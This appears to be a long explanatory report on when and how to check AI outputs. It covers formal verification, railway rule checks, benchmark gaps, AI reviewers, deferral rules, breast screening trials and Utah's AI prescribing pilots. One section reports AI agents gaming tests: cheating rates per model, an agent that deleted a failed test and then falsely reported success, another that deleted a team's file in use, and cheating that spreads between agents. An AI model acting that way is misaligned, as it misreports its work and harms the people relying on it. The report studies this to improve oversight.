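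Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, tested whether language models could write the conditions and other annotations used to prove a program correct. They removed these from 110 short Dafny programs, leaving the comments and test cases. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 then wrote replacements, using the verifier's error messages to correct failed attempts. The models succeeded on 108 programs, with two attempts on average. Each attempt cost about 8 US cents and took about half a minute, plus roughly ten seconds for the verifier.

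The verifier shows only that the conditions and the code agree, so Faria and colleagues also compared the conditions with expert-written ones. The two sets were logically equivalent for 106 of the 110 programs (96.4%). In the other four, the model's conditions matched the code's behavior instead of the behavior described in the comments. For instance, one comment described a search that returns any position where a value occurs in a list. The code returned the first position, and the model made this a requirement. The verifier accepted the condition, but it would reject an equally good program that returned a different position.

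The code in these four cases was right. But if a condition is copied from faulty code, the verifier could accept that code as correct, so the source of a specification matters. Faria and colleagues found that tests that should fail are a partial remedy. One such test claimed that the search must return the first position when the value occurs twice in a list. If the verifier could prove that claim, the postcondition was too strict. Using such tests, Claude corrected all four postconditions.

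Models can also pass the verifier without a valid proof, for example by inserting an unproved assumption. Faria and colleagues added safeguards against this but still advise people to inspect the results. Their programs averaged only about 23 lines, so the 96.4% figure can't be assumed to hold for large systems. Newer models would probably do better on programs this short.

### Checking railway data against rules

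A rule checker can be simpler than a program verifier because it examines finished data instead of everything a program might do. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) describes how the French company CLEARSY is developing such checks for ETCS, the European system that controls how fast and how far trains may go. Trains get some of this information from beacons on the track. In 2019, a French high-speed train running under ETCS passed through a set of points at 165 km/h where the limit was 100 km/h. Investigators later recommended using testing and formal proof tools to validate ETCS data.

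CLEARSY writes its rules in the mathematical language of the B method, a way of developing software together with proofs that it is correct. It uses only the language because it is checking data, not writing train software. One rule requires beacons in the same group to be at least 5 metres apart. A solver checks every pair on the same stretch of track and reports any that are too close, so an engineer only has to look at those pairs instead of the whole line.

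In a trial, the company applied 42 rules to station data with planted errors. The run took about five minutes. The data passed 28 rules and failed seven, each because of a planted error. The other seven rules had nothing to check. For example, one covered a type of equipment that the station didn't have. A program that reported only failures would have made the rules with nothing to check look like passes.

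CLEARSY found 147 rules in the official specifications it examined, but only 43 of them can be checked using its track data. By July 2026, it had formalised 22, or 15% of the total. Many of the others concern the train's own behaviour or the content of messages and need different tests. So a report that every rule has passed means little unless it also gives the number of rules that should have been checked.

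Claude drafted the rules from the specifications, and engineers review each draft. Some drafts confused two ways of measuring a position on the track. In another case, a simulator could not load a scenario from Claude because the file lacked required security codes. A rule that is too lenient causes no such error, so the engineers have to compare each rule with the specification. Lecomte and Germain plan to publish how many drafts the reviewers rejected and how long the reviews took.

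### Passing the tests and being good enough to use

Simulators and test suites can pass work that an expert would reject. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how often this happens on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software. An AI model writes a fix for each problem, and the fix counts as successful if it passes the tests.

METR recruited four maintainers of three of these projects to review 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers judged whether they would merge each change, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. As a control, they reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the AI models' acceptance rates by 68%. A model with an acceptance rate of 34% would score 50%.

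Even after this adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than on the tests. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some were only badly written, but others didn't solve the problem or broke other code.

A failed test was more informative than a passed one. Maintainers also reviewed changes that had failed the tests on 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had wrongly rejected a valid change.

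The models had one attempt, whereas a programmer normally gets comments and revises the code. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may have narrowed since. Human approval was also inconsistent, since maintainers in the control group rejected about a third of the changes their own projects had once accepted.

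Companies can narrow the gap by turning experts' standards into checks. AI Beat (2026) describes FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition that assesses whether a maintainer would merge a change. More than 20 maintainers each spent over 40 hours writing tasks and marking schemes, for a total of more than 800 hours. As with approving a method once, spending that much expert time is worthwhile only if people use the checks many times.

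### When an agent cheats on the test

Tests become less reliable when a machine learns to pass them without doing the task. Suppose 200 of 1,000 programs are faulty and the tests catch 90% of the faulty ones. Twenty faulty programs get through along with the 800 good ones, so 2.4% of the accepted programs are faulty. Now suppose the machine has learned to make 100 of the 200 faulty programs pass. Those 100 get through, as do 10 of the other 100, so 12% of the accepted programs are faulty. The same tests now catch 45% of the faulty programs instead of 90%.

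Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports further results and gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in storage that several teams shared, and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

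| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The rates are averages over 25 scenarios and are fairly uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%. But the differences between the best and worst models are far too large to be due to chance, so the choice of model affects how much a passed test can be trusted.

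*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe cases of overstated success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert and then reported that it had converted the tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A company can't assume that these rates apply to its own work.

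Agents can also learn to cheat from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, and 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. A company should therefore probably remove rejected cheats from any record its agents share.

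People and AI judges can both miss cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds loopholes into coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This resembles planting errors for human reviewers to find, and it has the same weakness, because an agent that rarely uses the known loopholes may still use others.

### How good are AI reviewers?

An AI reviewer can look for problems that nobody has turned into a rule, such as a confusing explanation. Its error rates are easiest to measure on faults with a known answer. Bąba and Chudziak tested an AI reviewer based on Gemini 3.7 Flash on 112 correct argument graphs and 404 copies with one planted fault each, such as a missing field or a circular argument. The reviewer checked each graph three times.

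The AI detected 93% to 100% of faults in all three runs, depending on the type of fault. But it flagged 11 of the 112 correct graphs (9.8%), and its verdict on 6.2% of the correct graphs changed between identical requests. It typically took 2.8 seconds, while an exact program took about a millisecond and by design made no mistakes on these faults.

Suppose 2% of 1,000 graphs are faulty. At these rates, the AI would flag about 19 of the 20 faulty graphs and 96 correct ones, so about five in every six flags would be wrong. Rejecting every flagged graph would waste a lot of good work. But a person who checked only the flagged graphs would read about 115 instead of 1,000 and miss about one fault. An AI reviewer can therefore be a useful filter even when it isn't reliable enough to make the final decision.

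Real faults may be harder to detect than planted ones, and these graphs had at most ten elements. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* covers 1.02 million reviewed pull requests in 207 projects. Reviews that involved AI agents tended to reach a decision faster, but their quality was no better. This fits Newman and colleagues' finding that developers who used AI for reviews had no less difficulty keeping up. The pull requests that went to AI reviewers may have differed from the rest, so the study doesn't show what AI review would do for a particular team.

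### Two checks that miss the same faults

A company might use a second reviewer to catch faults the first one misses. Suppose each misses 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer misses 20% of the faults that got past the first, so 4% of all faults get past both. If they miss exactly the same faults, 20% still get through.

Most pairs of reviewers probably fall somewhere in between. If both miss a share m of the faults and the correlation between their misses is c, the share that gets past both is

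m² + c × m × (1 − m)

With m at 20% and a correlation of 0.5, this is 12%, three times as many as with independent reviewers.

An AI that writes code and an AI that reviews it are likely to share some blind spots, especially if they are the same model. Elimelech and colleagues cite research in which models sometimes did worse after reconsidering their own reasoning without outside feedback. A reviewer from another developer might have different weaknesses, but it can't supply information that neither model has. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines about 400 bugs in AI-written code and traces many to the user's instructions. Among bugs that a user could recognise from a plain-language description of the program, 44% to 47% arose because the instructions left something open, which a second AI reading the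 same instructions would also have to guess.

Even an exact checker can miss the same errors as an AI reviewer if both lack the same information. In Bąba and Chudziak's experiment, the AI that generated the graphs entered invalid values for one field in 24 of the 112 graphs. The graph format didn't list the permitted values for that field, so neither the exact program nor the AI reviewer could detect the errors. Adding the list would let the exact program catch every case.

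A human reviewer who sees the AI's verdict isn't fully independent either, because of automation bias. To measure how many faults both miss, a company can plant 100 faults and have the expert review them without seeing the AI's verdicts. If the AI misses 20 and the expert catches only 10 of those, both miss 10 of the 100, even if the expert catches nearly all of the other 80.

### Tools that help a person check faster

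When instructions are unclear, the user has to say what they meant, but software can make that quicker. Yuan and colleagues propose verifiable literate programming, which translates AI-written Python code into structured English, mostly by fixed rules, so that the description matches what the code does. A language model then compares the description with the user's instructions and highlights lines that may not match. For example, the user might have to choose whether the program should skip an invalid record or report an error. After the user answers and the tool corrects the code, a separate program searches for inputs that break the properties the user confirmed.

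About 82% of the bugs in the study were visible in the English description. For most of these, the user needed to read only the faulty line and a few lines around it. The bugs that weren't visible in the description mainly involved details of Python and its libraries, which the tool is meant to check without the user.

Across two models and two benchmarks, the share of programs that passed all their tests rose from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%. But the users were language models with access to a correct solution, so they always had a reliable source for what the program should do. A smaller trial with eight people, half of them with little programming experience, had a pass rate in the same range, but it included only 16 attempts for each of the four methods it compared.

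The method saves time because users read the highlighted lines instead of the whole program, but they may never see a fault that the language model fails to highlight. The simulated users weren't allowed to point out faults that the tool hadn't shown them. Real users can, but they may be less likely to notice them, like the radiologists who missed the gorilla. Asking users to check a few randomly chosen passages that weren't highlighted would show how often the tool misses something.

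## When is a human check worth its cost?

An organisation can check some outputs and let the rest through, just as a user can read only the highlighted lines of a program. To choose well, it has to compare the average harm that a check prevents with the cost of the check.

### The value of one check

As in the break-even calculation for reviewers, p is the probability that an output is faulty, d is the detection rate and f is the false rejection rate. If releasing a faulty output causes a loss of L, a check avoids an average loss of p × d × L.

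Against this stand the cost of the reviewer's time (c), the cost of the delay (w) and the risk of a false rejection, which throws away a benefit of G. The check is worth making if

p × d × L > c + w + (1 − p) × f × G

Collecting the terms in p gives the error probability above which an output deserves a check:

p* = (c + w + f × G) ÷ (d × L + f × G)

At the parcel company, an expert might spend $50 of time checking a proposed route change, and the wait costs another $10. The expert catches 70% of faulty changes and rejects 5% of good ones. A good change saves $100, and a bad one that gets through costs $5,000. The check is worth its cost if the chance of a fault is above 65 ÷ 3,505, or about 1.9%. At a 3% chance, the check avoids $105 of expected loss for about $65, which includes the expected savings lost by rejecting good changes. At 1% it avoids only $35, so the company should let the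 change through unchecked.

If time cost nothing and both kinds of mistake did equal harm, the formula would reduce to the break-even error rate, f ÷ (d + f).

| Change to the example | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 1.9% |
| An escaped error costs $500,000 | 0.019%, or about 1 in 5,400 |
| Someone can reverse the error for $200 | 45% |
| The delay costs $500 | 16% |
| The reviewer catches only 35% of faults | 3.7% |

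The company should check every output when $500,000 is at stake, even if the machine is right 99.9% of the time. It shouldn't check at all when less than about $86 is at stake. The reviewer has a 70% chance of catching a fault, so even if the output were certain to be wrong, a check would save less on average than the reviewer's time and the delay would cost.

An error can be reversed cheaply only if somebody notices it in time. If people notice 90% of errors in time and reverse them for $200 each, and the other 10% still cost $5,000 each, the average loss per error is $680 and the threshold is about 14% instead of 45%.

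The cost of delay depends partly on how busy the reviewer is. If waiting costs $15 an hour, the $10 delay cost in the example corresponds to a 40-minute wait, the average for a single reviewer at 80% utilisation. At 95%, the average wait is 190 minutes, and the threshold rises from 1.9% to 2.9%. Once the delay costs $3,450 or more, no output is worth holding for this reviewer, however doubtful. The company then needs a fallback action or a check made in advance.

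### All or none

Factories used a simpler version of this rule long before machines wrote code. The statistician W. Edwards Deming described it in *Out of the Crisis*, and SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains it. A manufacturer buys parts, some of them defective. Inspecting one part costs k₁. If a defective part gets into a finished product, it costs k₂ to take the product apart, repair it and test it again. The manufacturer should inspect every part if the defective share is above k₁ ÷ k₂, and none if it is below.

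Deming's rule follows from the formula above if inspectors catch every defect, never reject a good part and cause no delay.

In one of Deming's examples, a television maker paid $0.30 to test each circuit and $30 to repair a set with a bad one, so testing every circuit would save money only if more than 1% were defective. Just 0.015% were, yet the company tested them all. With 60 circuits in each set, it wasted almost $18 per television. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25, while a mistake cost $500 to correct later, so checking every transaction would save money if more than one in 2,000 was wrong. The actual rate was one in 1,000, so the store should have checked them all.

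Every part has the same chance of being defective, so each inspection has the same expected gain or loss. Inspecting either all the parts or none is therefore cheaper than inspecting half.

The rule covers one kind of part and applies only if the manufacturer has replacements for defective ones and tests the finished product. The product must fail this test if the part is defective and pass if it isn't. The supplier's process must also be in statistical control, meaning that the share of defects varies only by chance around a steady level. The manufacturer still inspects a few parts to check this.

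Machine-generated solutions often break these conditions. There may be no final test before an output reaches a customer, and a new model version can suddenly change the error rate. Outputs also differ in ways that a reviewer or a program can detect beforehand. If a risk score separates doubtful outputs from the rest, each group has its own error probability, and the rule can lead to a different decision for each.

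Suppose 1,000 route changes have an average error probability of 1.5%, which is below the 1.9% threshold. A company that can't tell which changes are riskier should check none of them, because checking them all would lose about $12,400. If a risk score shows that 100 of them have a 10.5% chance of being faulty and the other 900 have a 0.5% chance, checking only those 100 gains about $30,300. About one in ten of the changes the reviewer checks is then faulty, instead of one in 67, which should also reduce the tendency to miss rare faults.

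### When there are more worthwhile checks than minutes

So far, we have assumed that the company can buy as much of the expert's time as it wants at a fixed price. In practice, the checks that pass the test may need more hours than its reviewers have. The company then has to rank those checks by the loss each avoids per minute of review and work down the list until the reviewers run out of time.

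The table shows an invented day's work for one expert. It assumes a detection rate of 70% and ignores delays and false rejections.

| Output | Number a day | Error probability | Loss from an error | Minutes per check | Loss avoided per check | Loss avoided per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for refrigerated goods | 3 | 5% | $40,000 | 60 | $1,400 | $23 |
| Routes for new customers | 10 | 10% | $2,000 | 10 | $140 | $14 |
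| Holiday timetables | 4 | 8% | $10,000 | 80 | $560 | $7 |
| Ordinary route changes | 30 | 2% | $3,000 | 10 | $42 | $4.20 |

Checking everything would take 900 minutes, but the expert has only 480. Following the ranking, the expert checks all the rules for refrigerated goods, all the new customers' routes and two and a half timetables, finishing the third the next day. Working in this order avoids an average loss of $7,000 a day, compared with about $4,900 for working in order of arrival.

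Ranking outputs by error probability alone would avoid only about $5,000 in losses, because it puts the refrigerated goods behind two less important kinds of output. Ranking them by the loss avoided per check, ignoring time, would avoid $6,300.

The expert spends the last available minute on a timetable, which avoids $7 of loss. Economists call this $7 the shadow price of the expert's time, and it is the true cost of a minute of review. If the expert earns $1 a minute, a ten-minute check of an ordinary route change costs $10 in pay and avoids $42 of loss. But the same ten minutes spent on a timetable would avoid $70, so the route change should go through unchecked.

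The gap between $7 and $1 also shows that the company has too few experts. A second expert, paid $480 a day, could check everything left over and avoid another $2,100 a day in losses. The two would then have an hour to spare each day, so a check would again cost only their wages.

A company with only one expert would never check ordinary route changes under this ranking, so it would soon not know whether their error probability was still 2%.

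### Letting the machine decide what to pass on

Every calculation so far needs an error probability for each output, and often the only estimate is the machine's own. A deferral rule has the machine handle some cases alone and pass the rest to a person. The simplest rule is a confidence threshold. If a check is worthwhile above an error probability of 1.9%, the machine acts alone when it is at least 98.1% confident.

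This rule works only if the machine's confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 98% of the outputs with a stated confidence of 98% are right. Suppose a model reports 99% confidence for 1,000 route changes, but only 95% of them are right. Under the rule, the expert checks none of them. Each check would have gained the company about $110, so it loses about $110,000 by skipping them.

Language models are a poor source of such estimates. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that AI agents based on language models frequently misstate their confidence. A company can compare a model's past confidence with its results and correct for the difference, for example by treating "99%" as 95%. But the correction may not hold in a new setting. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast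 cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography AI at 12 screening sites, its scores were distributed differently from before, and they had to recalibrate the threshold.

An uncalibrated score can still be useful if it ranks outputs correctly. When every error causes the same loss and every check takes equally long, a reviewer can start with the least confident outputs. But if losses differ, the company has to multiply each one by its probability, so the ranking alone isn't enough.

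When a machine has low confidence in its answer, a person won't necessarily do better. If the machine is 70% likely to be right about a case and the available expert 60%, passing the case to the expert makes a correct answer less likely. Researchers call a method that estimates both probabilities "learning to defer".

### Which person, and how tired?

The basic method is flawed because it sends every case to one analyst if that analyst is the best at everything. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) proposes DeCCaF, a system that takes each person's capacity into account. It was designed for tasks such as fraud detection, where accepting a fraudster costs far more than turning away an honest customer.

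In DeCCaF, a classifier estimates the probability that a bank account application is fraudulent, and another model estimates how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly. The second model learns from past decisions and needs only one analyst's verdict per case, which matters because few companies pay several people to judge the same case. A solver then assigns a whole batch at once, searching for the best overall result within each analyst's daily limit. It may give a case to the second-best analyst because the best one is more useful on another.

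Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on applications that an alert program had flagged, with nine simulated analysts and six combinations of alert rates and error costs. DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. In one combination, the cost was 15% lower than with random assignment and 6% lower than with an earlier method that picked the best available analyst for each case in turn. In another, where false alarms were assigned almost no cost, DeCCaF was no better than random assignment, probably because its model couldn't predict which analysts would be right.

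These results give little guidance on how many cases people should check, because people always decided about nine tenths of the alerts. The experiment divided them about equally among the nine analysts and the classifier. Alves and colleagues also point out that giving the hardest cases to the best analyst will make that analyst's record look worse. They suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, so that an employer can compare their performance fairly.

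DeCCaF does not account for how many cases an analyst has already handled that day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called FALCON that does. In the simulation, people's accuracy rises briefly as they warm up, then falls. FALCON learns by trial and error when to send a case to a person, within limits on the share of cases people may receive. It might send a difficult image to a fresh reviewer but leave an equally difficult one to the machine an hour later.

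Under the decision rule, if fatigue lowers the detection rate in the route example from 70% to 50%, the threshold rises from 1.9% to 2.6%, so a tired reviewer should see only the riskier changes.

FALCON was more accurate than four other methods on all four sets of images, whatever share of the cases went to reviewers, but the reviewers were simulated. In one set, their accuracy could fall to between 40% and 50% in a session of 200 images, which gives a big advantage to any system that accounts for fatigue. But FALCON also did best when their accuracy stayed above 80%. The simulation assumed, less realistically, that accuracy depended only on workload and not on the difficulty of the image. It also had no breaks, so it can't show whether a rest would have worked better than sending the remaining cases to the machine.

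### Saving time by failing fast

A system can also take too long to identify which questions need a human. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, may spend a minute or more on a question and still get it wrong. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) tests two ways of combining such models with a human expert on 500 of the hardest questions from a mathematics benchmark.

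In the simpler system, the reasoning model passes a question to the expert if its reasoning runs unusually long, because long reasoning tends to go with wrong answers. When Qwen3 passed 7.5% of the questions to the expert, its error rate on the rest fell from about 3% to less than 1%. The test had 500 questions, so that improvement comes from only about ten wrong answers. DeepSeek R1 also improved, but OpenAI's o3 did not, so a company would have to test this warning sign on its own model.

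The other system puts a faster model in front of the reasoning model. The fast model estimates the probability that its answer is right. If the probability is high, it gives that answer. If the probability is middling, it passes the question to the reasoning model, and if it is low, the question goes straight to the expert. The table shows the results when the fast model handled 60% of the questions without the reasoning model. Accuracy is calculated on the questions that didn't go to the expert, and averaged over shares of questions sent to the expert from 0% to 20%.

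| Reasoning model | Change in response time | Change in cost | Accuracy without the fast model | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | −37% | −46% | 96% | 91% |
| Qwen3 | −38% | −12% | 99% | 93% |
| o3 | −23% | −25% | 96% | 91% |

Zellinger and Thomson stress that accuracy stays above 90%, but the error rate at least doubles. For DeepSeek R1, the fast model saves about half a minute and 4 cents per question but adds about five wrong answers per 100. If a wrong answer costs $5,000, the extra errors cost about $250 per question on average. The fast model makes sense only where errors cost little or time is very short.

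The time saved was also less than expected. The fast model takes 12 seconds and DeepSeek R1 takes 90, so sending only 40% of the questions on to DeepSeek should cut the average time by 46%, but the actual cut was 37%. This is because the fast model answers the easy questions, so DeepSeek gets harder ones that take it longer. Zellinger and Thomson call this "latency drag".

A similar effect could affect the expert, who gets questions that are hard for people too. The study excludes this by assuming that the expert answers instantly and is always right. If the expert received 7.5% of all questions and spent ten minutes on each, the average response would take 45 seconds longer in either system, even without a queue. Saving half a minute would then cut the average response time by about a quarter instead of more than a third.

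### One reader or two

The MASAI trial in Swedish breast screening is a much better test, with real radiologists and about 106,000 women. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned women to this usual process or to one in which an AI system first gave their images a risk score from 1 to 10. In the AI group, one radiologist read images with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

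The manufacturer had set up the AI to give each score to about a tenth of the images, but only 7.2% received a 10. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) compared the two groups' screening results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round or within two years.

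| | With AI | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. Interval cancers were 12% less common, though chance could explain this. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial met its standard of ruling out a 20% increase.

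The trial is strong evidence that a screening programme can drop most second readings if it uses AI in this way. It doesn't show that assigning readers by risk accounted for the extra cancers found, because the AI also marked suspicious areas on images with scores of 8 or more and showed radiologists every score. Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to make radiologists look harder at high-risk images, where cancer is more common, and raise fewer false alarms about the others. To separate these effects, a trial would have to give both groups the scores and marks and vary only the number of readers.

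The AI flagged the riskiest 1.2% of the images, and radiologists had instructions to call those women back unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They used their own judgement and called back only 39% of them, which prevented many false alarms. A radiologist still read every image, so the trial supports removing a second check but not the only one.

A commentator in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* cautions that the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and that the radiologists had moderate to high experience. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial also did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm. Many Swedish regions have nevertheless started to use the method, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

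Whether using the AI saves money depends on its price and on what radiologists do with the time they would have spent on the 48,000 readings. Breast radiologists are scarce in many countries, so their time may be worth much more than their pay.

### What the calculation leaves out

Some losses, such as a death or a wrongful refusal of asylum, have no agreed price. An organisation still puts an implicit price on such losses when it decides which outputs to check, and it can find that price by solving the formula for the cost of an error. With the costs in the route example, leaving outputs with an error probability of 0.1% unchecked makes sense only if an error costs less than about $93,000. If the people in charge wouldn't defend that figure in public, they should check more outputs.

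The formula also relies on averages. A company can absorb a hundred losses of $5,000, but a single loss large enough to bankrupt it is worse than the same sum spread over many years. It should therefore check for errors that could cause such a loss, even when the average loss alone wouldn't justify the check.

The result also depends on whose losses the formula counts. If a benefits office wrongly refuses a claim, correcting the mistake might cost the office $50, while the claimant loses a month's rent. An office that counts only its own costs will check too little. If an office ranks claims by the money at stake, it will check small claims last, although those claimants may be the least able to afford the loss.

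Often nobody knows the error probability. When an escaped error costs $500,000, the company needs to know whether the probability is above 1 in 5,400. A few hundred past reviews aren't enough to determine that, even if every output was right. Until it has better evidence, the company should assume the probability is above the threshold and keep checking.

Confident errors are harder to deal with, because a system that refers only its uncertain cases to a person won't refer these. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports a retrospective analysis in which an AI gave 26 of 1,254 cancers the lowest of its ten risk scores. Of those 26, 23 were interval cancers, which radiologists hadn't found at screening either, so a second reader might not have helped.

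A better model doesn't necessarily solve this. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a mammography AI. The newer version improved on the cancers that radiologists had already found at screening, giving its highest score to 93.5% of them, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45%.

The machine is also likely to make confident errors when its instructions omit a requirement, as with the late insulin. If a company sends its expert only the plans the machine is uncertain about, the expert will never see these errors.

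Finally, the formula assigns no value to checking a correct output. A person whose claim a program has correctly refused may still want an official to listen, explain the refusal and take responsibility for it. An office could include the value of this in the benefits of a check. At the costs in the route example, any value above $65 would justify a check even if the program never made a mistake. But the claimant gets that benefit only if the official really considers the case.

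## How can checking be relaxed safely, and where does the law forbid it?

An organisation that doesn't know its machine's error rate has to check every output at first. If it finds few faults, it can relax its checks, usually by reviewing outputs after they take effect and later by reviewing only a sample. How soon it can do so depends on how much a run of good results proves, and in some fields the law forbids it.

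### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne. Adults fill in a questionnaire, scan their faces with a phone, and get a treatment plan within about 15 minutes. The system can choose only from preapproved topical treatments and doesn't cover severe acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

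ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes, in the company's words, how physician oversight loosens in three stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the next stage, for up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week. After that, physicians review a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the system passed to a physician. ASCO AI in Oncology instead mentions one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third.

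To reach the next stage, the system has to agree with physicians in 95% of cases and cause no serious adverse events, and the state has to approve the move in writing.

### What 100 clean cases show

Suppose the system makes errors at a rate p, and each case is independent of the others. The probability that n cases in a row contain no error is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

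(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large n, the solution is close to p = 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After 100 cases with no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 3%.

That assumes reviewers notice every error. If they catch only a share d, the bound rises to 3 ÷ (d × n).

| Cases without a detected error | Upper bound if reviewers catch every error | Upper bound if they catch 70% |
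|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 4.3% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.14% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.014% |

A second physician helps a little. Two physicians who each catch 70% of errors would together catch 91% if their misses were independent, which would lower the bound after 100 cases from 4.3% to 3.3%.

Ruling out an error rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 reviewed cases with no errors. If one contains an error, it takes about 47,000. A service that issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and reviewed a tenth of them would need 25 years to collect 30,000 reviews.

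The acne pilot's target of 95% agreement allows physicians to disagree with five of the first 100 prescriptions, which is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 90%. Nolla reports that clinicians already agree with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. If the state applied the target to exactly 100 cases, a system with a true agreement rate of 96% would pass about four times in five, but one with a rate of 92% would also pass nearly one time in five.

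Many disagreements are probably harmless, since two dermatologists may prefer different creams. The requirement that there be no serious adverse events matters more, and the table applies to it. If none of 500 patients has such an event, the true rate could still be 6 in 1,000.

These figures also depend on later patients resembling the early ones. If only five of the first 100 patients have dark skin and the AI makes no mistakes on them, its error rate for people with dark skin could still be as high as 45%.

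### What sampling would let through

Since January 2026, an earlier pilot in Utah has used an AI system from the company Doctronic to handle requests to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the system's output in real time for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000.

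TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the pilot's first five months, the AI recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before deciding on the rest. They considered 31% of the referrals unnecessary.

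They give a rough idea of what Utah would gain and lose by moving to sampling. Of every 100 requests, physicians would still handle the 28 referrals. If they also reviewed a tenth of the 72 renewals, they would see about 35 cases instead of 100. But six or seven of the 72 renewals would go out without the extra information a physician would have asked for.

The harm from those renewals could be small. After about three months, the state reported no serious safety incidents, and the company had rated the disagreements it analysed as no more than "minor-to-moderate risk" (Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). But physicians were still approving every renewal then, so patients hadn't yet been exposed to the AI's unchecked decisions.

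### Why a sample can't rule out rare disasters

Some skin cancers look like pimples. Suppose an acne system mistakes a cancer for acne in one of every 20,000 patients. There is a 97.5% chance that this won't happen to any of the first 500 patients, so the pilot would probably reach its final stage without a missed cancer. If 200,000 people then used the system, it would miss about ten cancers. A physician reviewing a 10% sample would see one of them on average, but only after the patient had started acne treatment, and might make the same mistake from the same photographs.

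Sampling more heavily has limited benefit, because physicians would have to review about 60,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing even one such case.

Protection against rare errors has to come mostly from limiting what the machine may do and noticing harm quickly. The acne system can't prescribe pills, and patients can message a physician at any time. Doctronic's system can't start a new treatment or renew controlled substances. These limits work before anyone finds the error. However, neither company's limits would help a patient who mistakes a cancer for acne and sees no reason to message a physician.

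### Why a new model restarts the count

Five hundred clean cases are evidence only about the model that handled them. A new model may fail on different patients, so the count restarts at zero when the company installs one. A company that reviews 100 cases a month and changes its model every month can never bring the upper bound on its current model's error rate below about 3%.

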